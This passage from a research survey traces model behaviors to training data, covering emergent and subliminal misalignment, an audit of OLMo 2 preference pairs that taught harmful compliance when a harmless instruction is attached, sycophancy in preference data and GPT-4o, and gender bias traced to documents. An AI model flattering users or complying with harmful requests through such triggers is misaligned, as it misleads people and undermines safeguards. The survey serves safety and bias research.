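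Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone about finance than when summarizing a medical text. Misalignment did transfer strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do. Models also misbehaved more often on test prompts that left more room for an answer that was harmful but still made sense, such as an open question about a risky investment.

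To study the effect of task difficulty, the team trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first or the last step of a sequence, and the team labeled one aligned and the other misaligned. They taught the model to give the aligned answer in every topic, then trained it to give the misaligned answer in one topic. The misaligned answers spread more to other topics when the model had learned the task well. This may be because the model handles a well-learned task the same way in every topic, so training on one topic also changes its answers in the others.

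The comparison covers only six tasks, and the trend was weaker once the researchers accounted for how much the model had changed in the topic it was trained on. Neither answer is harmful in itself, so the experiment tests how a changed rule spreads, not malice. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, concluded more broadly that how harmful examples spread misalignment depends on the structure of the data and how difficult the task is for the model.

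Difficulty could help explain why the influential examples differ between models, since a question that is easy for one model may be hard for another. Nobody has tested this on the bad-advice data. The difference between tasks explains less there, because every example has the same task, giving advice. It better explains why some datasets cause more misalignment than others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that format has a similar effect. Rewriting the prompts of several datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, in different formats without changing the content could greatly change how strongly the data misaligned a model.

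Whether a person or a language model wrote the examples may also matter. A language model generated all the advice in the EleutherAI study. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on flawed data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Rankings of synthetic advice may not apply to human-written data.

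Sometimes fine-tuning causes misalignment even though no single example is harmful. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through text that seems unrelated to it. Askin and colleagues made versions of Llama 3.1 8B that gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average. They had these teachers answer ordinary prompts, used another model to filter out harmful answers, and trained fresh copies of Llama on the rest. The students gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Even students trained on the teachers' answers to math problems gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time.

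In another experiment, students learned to match a teacher's probabilities for every token, so the text could come from a different model. With the same medical tutoring text, the students' average misalignment rate was 52.8% when the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring, but 12.8% when it was misaligned on sports summaries. A harmfulness classifier would score the text the same in both cases, but gradients of the actual training loss would differ because that loss includes the teacher's probabilities.

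## Tracing unwanted compliance and sycophancy to preference data

The bad-advice datasets were harmful by design. Preference data is supposed to improve a model, but it can still teach traits that nobody intended, because a pair records which answer won and not why. In DPO, the form of preference training described earlier, a pair pushes the parameters in proportion to

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

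where $y^+$ is the accepted answer to the prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one. The model therefore learns from everything that differs between the two answers. If the accepted answer is more accurate, longer and more flattering, the pair teaches all three.

A difference between answers has a lasting effect on the trained model if, across the whole dataset, it appears more often in winning answers than in losing ones, whatever the reason. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found an example in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Most raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left, and these answers apparently lost because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on these pairs could still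 learn to avoid the topic when it is relevant.

### The OLMo 2 audit

Xiao and Aranguri investigated a more serious accident in OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, published its 378,341 preference pairs and the versions of the model from before and after preference training. To make each pair, the institute drew answers to a prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o, rather than people, grade them. The best answer became the accepted one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the rest.

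The audit describes both the model's changes and the training pairs as differences between activations. For a prompt that the two versions answer differently, the behavior vector is

$$b=a(x,y_{\text{after}})-a(x,y_{\text{before}})$$

Here $a$ is again the average activation over the answer. For a training pair, the corresponding vector is

$$d=a(x,y^+)-a(x,y^-)$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of $b$ and $d$. It is high if the activations move in the same direction from the rejected to the accepted answer as they do with the change in behavior. All activations come from the model before preference training, so the vectors are comparable. The score resembles the projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own answer.

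### Discovering behaviors by clustering

Neither vector requires naming the behavior, so researchers can also use the method to look for changes nobody expected. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 350 prompts from real conversations and 350 preference pairs, and computed the similarity between every prompt and every pair. They then sorted the table with Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination adds the least variation within groups. This places prompts affected by the same kinds of pairs next to each other.

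One cluster concerned bold text, which the model used about six times as often after preference training. Another concerned greetings, where the average reply grew from about 20 to 34 tokens. A third contained harmful requests that the model refused before preference training and fulfilled afterward. In the matching preference pairs, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Other pairs in the data favored refusal, but the model still learned to comply with these requests. Similar clusters appeared in eight more samples.

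The same procedure found harmful roleplay in Olmo 3. On the prompts in that cluster, the rate of harmful answers rose from 39.3% to 70.0% during preference training. The increase is probably smaller for roleplay in general, because the procedure favors prompts on which the two versions differ.

The researchers then traced a stranger behavior: OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests when the user attached a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model almost never complied, with or without the instruction. Afterwards, it still refused nearly all the plain requests but gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time when a request came with an instruction. The rate was 25% for the 32-billion-parameter version. A safety test that uses only plain requests would miss this behavior, even though people routinely attach such instructions.

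Clustering alone may not have found this behavior. The paper credits the clustering method with finding it, but Xiao and Aranguri explain in an account published by Goodfire, Aranguri's company, that they first noticed it because some prompts in the chat data had an unusual format. They don't claim that clustering alone would find it again. The clusters mix requests that have an attached instruction with ordinary harmful requests, so someone still has to notice that the instruction makes the difference.

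### Removing pairs and reversing labels

To build a vector for this behavior, Xiao and Aranguri had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that only the finished model answered harmfully, and only when an instruction was attached. Then they averaged the 150 behavior vectors. Adding the average to the earlier model's activations raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on requests with an instruction, and had little effect on requests without one. The vector therefore represents the conditional behavior and not just harmfulness.

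They compared this ranking with two others. One used LESS, the gradient method, adapted to preference pairs. The other used GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of both answers and ranked a pair high if the accepted answer was much more toxic than the rejected one. The researchers removed the top pairs or reversed their labels, repeated the preference training, and tested each model on 120 requests from real conversations, with 100 answers per request. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with the original data.

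| Change to the data | Random | LESS | Activations | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs removed | 6.78 | 3.75 | 5.13 | 3.48 |
| 12,000 pairs removed | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| 30,000 pairs removed | 6.67 | 5.78 | 2.86 | 3.61 |
| 3,000 labels reversed | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| 12,000 labels reversed | 5.16 | 2.57 | 6.33 | 4.63 |
| 30,000 labels reversed | 4.96 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 3.73 |

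Removing 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, worked best with the activation ranking. The judge and LESS better suit a developer who wants to remove as little as possible, because either one halved the rate with only 3,000 pairs. LESS became much less effective at 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the gradients it uses measure a local sensitivity that becomes noisy further down the ranking, whereas similarity in activations reflects meaning and stays reliable.

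Reversing 30,000 labels chosen by the activation ranking gave the lowest rate in the table, 1.66%. Reversing 30,000 random labels also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, so some of the reduction doesn't depend on choosing the right pairs. Random reversals may lower the rate by weakening whatever the model learns from preference training, including the fault.

The smaller reversals don't fit the earlier estimate that reversing a pair's label has about twice the effect of removing the pair. With 3,000 pairs, reversal worked less well than removal for every ranking, and with 12,000, reversing pairs chosen by the activation ranking worked less well than reversing random ones. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that reversal needs a minimum number of corrected pairs, but reversing 12,000 pairs chosen by LESS reduced the rate to 2.57%.

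Noise could explain some of these irregularities. The three random removals gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so retraining can apparently shift the result by 1.5 points without any targeted change. The reported margin of error for the original data, 0.36 points, looks too small. Even 12,000 independent answers would give a margin of almost 0.5 points, and answers to the same request are not independent. The differences of four or five points are still convincing, unlike those of less than one point.

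The side effects came mostly from reversal itself. Reversing 30,000 pairs chosen by the activation ranking lowered accuracy on school math from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.8% to 11.2%. Reversing random pairs had nearly the same effect (68.5% and 10.8%). Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by activations left math accuracy unchanged and raised these refusals slightly, to 9.2%.

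Xiao and Aranguri summarize the five highest-ranked pairs. Each has a request for crude, mocking or sexual text, an accepted answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. The researchers consider such pairs mislabeled, which is clear for some but debatable for others, such as a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. A low score doesn't mean that a pair is good, since one of the five lowest-ranked pairs rewards a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

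The audit doesn't establish why GPT-4o preferred the harmful answers. A refusal follows none of the user's instructions about tone or length, so a grader that rewards following instructions might give it a lower score. This would also explain why an attached instruction triggers the behavior. But when the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate instruction following as well as toxicity, its ranking was no better.

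### Removing source models

Because the answers came from 20 known models, the researchers could also look for bad sources. For each model, they calculated the share of its accepted answers that were in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair with an answer from any of the four models with the highest shares, and retrained. They also included a variant of the activation ranking that compares a pair with each of the 150 behavior vectors and takes the highest similarity.

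| Ranking | Accepted answers from the four models | Harmful answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, average vector | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| Activations, closest single vector | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| LESS | 49,159 | 3.28% |
| Judge | 32,099 | 3.03% |

The 1.17% rate is the lowest in the audit, but the test doesn't show that the four models caused the behavior. It removed at least a quarter of the data, about three times as much as the largest removal of individual pairs, with no control that removed the same amount at random. The behavior emerged gradually during preference training, so a shorter run on less data might have shown less of it anyway. The comparison between rankings is also unfair, because the judge's four models supplied only about a third as many accepted answers.

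The four models selected also differed between rankings, and no model stood out by much. The most over-represented model, InternLM-2.5-20B, had 1.9% of its accepted answers in the top 3,000, compared with 0.8% for the dataset as a whole. Dropping this model discards about 50 unflagged answers for every flagged one. Still, math accuracy didn't fall, so a developer with plenty of data may find this loss acceptable.

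### Costs and limits

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes building the vector, which required GPT-5-mini to rate 3.2 million answers, 400 for each of the 8,000 requests. The rating alone would cost about $2,000 at the price per answer that the researchers paid to rate the training pairs. LESS used the same 150 requests, but the judge needs none of this preparation. The judge may therefore be the least expensive option for tracing one known behavior. The activation method is more attractive for tracing many behaviors, because developers can reuse the vectors for the pairs.

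All the retraining results concern one behavior in one model family. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because other competitive open models don't come with the training data and intermediate versions that the test requires. They haven't tested the method on supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### What human preferences reward

A reader can often recognize a harmful answer from the text alone. Sycophancy is harder to spot in preference data because agreeing with the user is appropriate when the user is correct.

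The first detailed analysis came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

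$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if there is no difference. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the raters valued the feature, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. If truthfulness and matching the user's beliefs both had this weight, an answer that confirmed a user's mistake would tie with an otherwise equally good answer that corrected it.

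Sharma and colleagues also tested optimizing answers to match such preferences, using the preference model behind Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic chatbot. Stronger optimization increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Picking the best of many answers with this model gave less truthful results than picking with a version prompted to favor truthful answers. So the preferences contributed to sycophancy, but not consistently.

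This approach can only find features that someone thought to list. Movva and colleagues avoided this limit by training a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two answers' text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. The autoencoder describes each pair with about four of 32 learned features. A language model then names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how the feature affects the win rate between answers of equal length. Across seven datasets, these features recovered about two-thirds of the predictive power of a fine-tuned reward model, a model trained to predict which answer people prefer.

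The datasets often contradicted one another. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that refused a request. In HH-RLHF, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to be chosen. Raters in Community Alignment favored optimistic answers that left out criticism, while Reddit users preferred a critical stance. A developer who mixes these datasets trains the model on conflicting preferences.

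Movva and colleagues also used the features to find particular pairs to correct. They reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels where voters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Training a reward model on the corrected data raised its accuracy on safety comparisons from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would get 25%), without measurably changing its other abilities. This supports the OLMo 2 result on human data, although the team tested only the reward model, not a chatbot trained with it.

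Neither study establishes whether agreeing with the user was warranted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to judge whether the claims in each user's message were valid and to rate how far each answer agreed with the user. On 299 test items, this grader matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more with the user. The gap is the first row minus the third, in percentage points.

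| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF fairly well, but Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The difference may arise because Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to imagine that they had written the requests.

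A weak preference in the data can also have a disproportionate effect. When the two answers in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, and training can reinforce any pattern that is rewarded on average. The researchers warn that a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims may learn to agree in general. They didn't train any model on the datasets, so they can't say how strong the effect is. The missing experiment is to change the pairs that reward unwarranted agreement and retrain, as Xiao and Aranguri did for compliance. Preference data also may not be the main source of sycophancy, since Yang and colleagues' activation scores for it were highest for supervised fine-tuning data.

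In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did train models, with a language model as the grader. They picked 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a grader favor sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for these values from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness still penalized answers that challenged the user's position. For each value, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning twice, once with a rubric that emphasized the value and once with a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

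After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the grader's rubric emphasized the values, 36.9% when it emphasized their opposites, and 37.9% when it was neutral. Emphasizing the value gave a higher rate than emphasizing its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap grew from 0.3 to 3 points during training. For 20 randomly chosen values, the emphasis sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The cause of the increase is one sentence in the rubric that affects the reward of every answer, so ranking individual answers would be an indirect way to find it.

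### The GPT-4o episode

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

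On May 2, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

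OpenAI called this an early assessment. To reach it, the company compared what had changed with what it already knew about each signal. It did not report retraining the model without one of the changes. The explanation is plausible and fits the research on human preferences, but the comparison is weaker evidence than a retraining test.

Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the updated model liked it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal used in training, so it was poorly suited to showing that people were rewarding flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update because of the positive user data.

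Clustering might have helped at this point, because it doesn't require anyone to name a behavior and test for it first. OpenAI could have compared the old and new models' answers to ordinary conversations and looked for groups of prompts where the answers had changed in the same way. Clustering found longer greetings in OLMo 2, so it could plausibly have found more praise in GPT-4o.

After the withdrawal, attribution to single examples could have shown which ratings caused the sycophancy. If the thumbs-ups with the highest attribution scores came mostly from conversations about personal problems, for example, the company could have removed or downweighted those and kept the rest. Keeping the other ratings would have been useful because, according to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

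However, scores for single examples would not have tested the company's main explanation. The company suspected that the changes caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own, and such scores can miss this kind of interaction. Reinforcement learning also has no fixed set of answers to score. Retraining the model without each of the three named changes, one at a time, would take three runs, and testing every combination would take eight.

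Part of the sycophancy may have come from information the model had about the user, rather than from its training data. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, without further training. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini.

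## Tracing social bias and stereotypes to documents

Stereotypes mostly come from news articles, encyclopedias and web pages that nobody wrote for training a model, whereas the preference pairs in the OLMo 2 audit came from a pipeline that the model's developers designed. Researchers first framed the question of where stereotypes originate precisely for word embeddings, which give every word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Embeddings were in wide commercial use before researchers noticed that they reproduced analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker".

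### The word association test

In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test. They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. The embedding version compares two equally large sets of target words, $S$ and $T$, such as science and arts words, by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as male and female words. For a single target word $c$, the association is

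$$g(c)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(c,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(c,b)$$

and the bias score for the whole embedding is

$$B=\frac{\text{mean}_{s\in S}\,g(s)-\text{mean}_{t\in T}\,g(t)}{\text{std}_{c\in S\cup T}\,g(c)}$$

Here is an invented case with four target words:

| Word | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
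| chemistry | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| poetry | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| dance | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The science words average 0.15 and the arts words −0.15, a gap of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.183, so the score is 0.30/0.183, or about 1.64. Scores lie between −2 and 2, and a score of zero means the two sets of target words have the same average association. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the score depend on how consistently the sets differ, not on how large the difference is. If every association in the table were a tenth as large, the score would still be 1.64.

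The result also depends on the association tested. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used longer word lists and confirmed an earlier finding that European-American names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American names do. But it found no clear difference in pleasantness between men's and women's names.

### Why GloVe makes the estimate affordable

The test gives one association score for the whole embedding. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) asked how much each document contributes to that score. They defined a document's contribution as how much the score would change if the embedding were retrained without that document.

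They worked with GloVe, a common embedding method. GloVe first counts how often each pair of words appears close together. With $X_{ij}$ for the count of words $i$ and $j$, it then finds word vectors $w_i$, context vectors $u_j$ and constants $b_i$ and $c_j$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\big(w_i^{\top}u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $f$ gives more weight to common pairs. The counts for a corpus are the sum of the counts for its documents, so removing a document from the data only requires a subtraction.

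Retraining on the new counts would still take too long to do for every document, and the full Hessian for the larger of the two corpora would have had about 86 million rows. Brunet and colleagues therefore let only the word vectors $w_i$ change and treated everything else as fixed. Each word vector then depends only on its own row of counts, and the Hessian splits into one small block $H_i$ per word. Let $V$ be the number of words in the vocabulary, and let $\Delta_i$ be how much the subtraction changes the gradient of the loss on row $i$. The new vector is then approximately

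$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}\,H_i^{-1}\Delta_i$$

The test for science and arts uses only 32 words. For each document, the method updates whichever of these words appear in it and recomputes the score.

The simplification probably also improves accuracy. With the other parameters fixed, each word vector solves a weighted least-squares problem, which has a single minimum. Unlike large neural networks, this setup comes close to meeting the conditions under which the influence formula holds.

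### Predicted and measured change

The team used 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They ran the test for gender, science and arts, and a harmless one that compares how close musical instruments and weapons are to pleasant and unpleasant words. The gender test gave scores of 0.96 for Wikipedia and 1.14 for the *Times*.

Training GloVe twice on the same text gives slightly different scores, and this variation hides the effect of a single article. Brunet and colleagues therefore removed groups of 10 to 10,000 articles that their method picked as raising or lowering the score most, and trained five new embeddings without each group. Across the two corpora and two tests, the method's predictions explained 98.6% to 99.7% of the variation in the measured scores.

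These figures are less impressive than they look, because each compares only ten groups, half chosen to raise the score and half to lower it, so a method that got only the direction right would do quite well. The random controls are better evidence. Of the 40 selected groups, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with only 2 of 36 randomly chosen groups, about as many as one would expect by chance.

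The method also beat a simpler one based directly on word counts. The table shows how much the gender score for Wikipedia changed after removing the articles each method ranked as most biasing. A fall of more than 100% means the association reversed.

| Articles removed | Chosen by word counts | Chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

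In the *Times*, removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association. The predictions understated the change in such cases but kept the groups in the right order. Removing 10,000 selected articles also lowered the score for word2vec, an embedding method not used to choose them, from 1.35 to 0.11.

*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) describes the agreement as remarkable and the estimates as a trustworthy proxy for retraining. That seems right for groups of articles, but nobody could check the estimates for single articles in the same way.

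### What the influential articles contained

Most of the 50 most influential *Times* articles make intuitive sense. Several obituaries of male astronomers raised the score, as did "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list almost entirely of men, while interviews with female doctors and scientists lowered it. But a guide to Long Island events also raised the score, even though it announced an astronomy event by a women's science group.

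Some of the influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, so a search for "physics" near "he" would have missed them. They used related words, which shift the test words' vectors indirectly.

Astronomy comes up so often because "astronomy" was the rarest science word in the test, just as "hers" was the rarest female word. GloVe places a rare word from few co-occurrence counts, so a handful of articles can move it a long way. A word's frequency, on a logarithmic scale, explained 83% of the variation in how far the removals moved it relative to the other test words. Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this sensitivity to manipulate the test.

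The effect also appeared under a second measure. When the team projected the same science and arts words onto a gender direction, removing 10,000 articles moved the words as expected. A test on science words that were not used to rank the articles would have been more convincing, because the removals may have changed the position of "astronomy" much more than the embedding's general association of science with men.

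### What changes with language models

In a language model, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so researchers have to insert the test words into sentence templates, as *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) explains. The choice of templates then affects the measurement.

Measures of bias also give inconsistent results. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) found that different embedding methods could emphasize or downplay a bias, and that user-generated text may be less biased than encyclopedic text. According to research reviewed in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), bias in a language model's internal representations may not correlate strongly with bias in its behavior. Documents that rank high for one measure may therefore matter little for another.

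The larger difficulty is that a stereotype can come from ratios across an entire corpus rather than from any single page. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) examined the training text of ELMo, an early language model. Male pronouns were three times as common as female ones and appeared more often with occupation words, even for stereotypically female occupations. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large public training corpus, found that words such as "military" and "criminal" were associated more with "he", while "married" and "little" were associated more with "she". The text around the two pronouns did not differ significantly in how positive it was.

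Thaler and colleagues compared such ratios with a model's output. For each of 220 occupations, they took up to 100,000 documents from Dolma, the pretraining corpus of the first OLMo model, and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female than with male words. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. They also prompted OLMo 7B and two fine-tuned versions of it about the same occupations and collected over 3 million responses.

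The base model's gender ratios for the occupations correlated strongly with those in the data, although the model associated the occupations with women slightly less than the data did. Fine-tuning increased the representation of women overall, but the stereotypes about who does which job persisted.

Two of the study's measures are easy to misread. One compares each occupation's gender ratio with an even split. Construction scores 0.37, while healthcare support scores 0.01, almost unbiased, because women are so rare in the corpus that sectors typically associated with them come out close to even. The other averages the change in women's share from training data to output across all occupations. If a model raised the share of women among nurses from 70% to 80% and lowered it among engineers from 20% to 10%, the average change would be zero, although both stereotypes had become stronger.

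### Swapping pronouns in Pythia

A correlation between data and output doesn't prove causation. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the data caused the output by repeating the end of pretraining with altered text. Pythia is a family of language models trained on the Pile, and its developers published the data, its exact order and many saved versions of each model.

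The researchers took four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the point where 7% of training remained. They continued training on the same text, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried this with the last 21% of training. Because nothing else changed, the comparison isolates the effect of the pronouns.

One test, WinoBias, describes two people by their occupations, such as a mover and a librarian, and has the model choose "him" or "her" to replace one of them. The score is the share of stereotypical choices, and 50% means no bias. The swap lowered this score for every model, and the largest model went from favoring stereotypical answers to favoring the opposite. The other test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences. The swap reduced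 bias on this test too, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. The models' ability to predict the last word of a passage barely declined.

This is good evidence that pronoun frequencies influence gender bias, but it is less clear what the models learned. If half of the WinoBias questions concern stereotypically female jobs, a model that always answered "her" would score 50% and appear unbiased. A general preference for feminine pronouns could therefore explain part of the improvement, though not the largest model's fall below 50%. CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the bias or the test was unstable.

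The swap also changed pronouns everywhere, so it can't show which documents mattered. Biderman and colleagues suggested using influence functions to find out.

### Influence scores for stereotypes

Early influence-based work mostly studied smaller models. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extended influence functions to models trained on one task and tested on another, such as word embeddings trained to predict words and then tested for bias. Its experiments used the influence scores to fine-tune word2vec and change its measured bias. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023) uses a bias measure as the target $\phi$. It labels a training example helpful if removing it would increase the bias, and harmful otherwise.

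*Mitigating Bias for Question Answering Models by Tracking Bias Influence* (2023) estimates how each question influences a model's bias and penalizes that influence during training. The method reduced bias and preserved accuracy. But it only handles pairs of groups, such as male and female or white and Black, and it misses much of the bias because it acts only on strong signals.

The gender experiment by Pan and colleagues is closer to the cases in earlier sections because it retrained chat-sized models. The team mixed 150 gender-biased biographies into 10,000 ordinary ones and trained models to name each person's occupation. They measured bias by how much more often a model recognized male physicians as physicians than female ones. The planted biographies widened this gap from 4 to 16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and from 2 to 8 points for Gemma-2-9B. Removing the 100 examples with the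 highest gradient similarity returned Gemma's gap to its original 2 points, although more than half of the planted biographies remained. For Llama, the removal took out 61 of the 150 planted biographies but narrowed the gap only to 14 points.

The cause in this experiment was also known and concentrated, unlike the ratios in the Pile. *DATE-LM* includes a toxicity and bias filtering task, but it uses harmful answers, not stereotypes. Most influence work on stereotypes concerns gender, so there is less evidence about race and religion.

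Some studies trace stereotypes to parts of the model rather than to documents. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) estimates which layers make a stereotyped answer more likely. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) switches off individual internal features and finds that none reduces the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by more than 2.38%, with an average effect of at most 0.03%. This suggests that stereotypes are spread across many parts of the model. A small set of documents could still have caused them, since training on a small set of examples can change many parts of a model at once.

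### From a higher score to the source of a stereotype

Brunet and colleagues showed that removing 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the *Times*, reverses the association between science and men. It doesn't follow that the stereotype comes from those articles.

The bias score is the net effect of articles that raise it and articles that lower it. Suppose the first group adds 1,000 points and the second subtracts 900, leaving 100. Removing a few articles that add 150 points would change the score to −50, even though those articles supplied only 15% of the points added. The Wikipedia results are consistent with this explanation, since removing 300 articles reversed the score and removing a different 300 raised it by 84%. An influence ranking shows where an edit would be most effective, but finding where most of the bias comes from would also require adding up the small contributions of all the other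 articles.

An article that reports discrimination against women can also lower the score. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition, was one of the articles that lowered it most, because it places words for women near "astronomy". GloVe only counts neighboring words, so "few women work in astronomy" and "many women work in astronomy" have almost the same effect on it.

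A language model can distinguish these sentences, which creates a different problem. Training on an article that quotes a stereotype to refute it makes those words more likely in similar contexts. If the target behavior is the log-probability of a stereotyped sentence, the article may rank high even though it could teach the model to reject the stereotype. A better target would contrast endorsing the stereotype with rejecting it. Retraining without the critical articles would then show whether they had strengthened or weakened the bias.

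Other articles raise the score by accurately describing an unequal world. The obituaries and the list of academy members aren't prejudiced, but they may contribute to the model's bias because they reflect who could become an astronomer or join the academy. Training data doesn't always match the world, however. Thaler and colleagues found that women made up a smaller share of the people in Dolma's text about occupations than of the American workforce. Part of that gap may come from older texts and texts from other countries, but a model that learns from the corpus will still underestimate how many women do these jobs today.

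### What filtering for bias can remove

Deleting stereotypical text can make a group less visible. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences that connect a person with an occupation. Of these, 700 are about men and 300 are about women, and 200 of the 300 describe homemakers and nurses. Deleting those 200 weakens the stereotype, but women's share of the remaining sentences falls from 30% to 12.5%. This is a realistic risk because few occupations in Dolma appear mainly with women.

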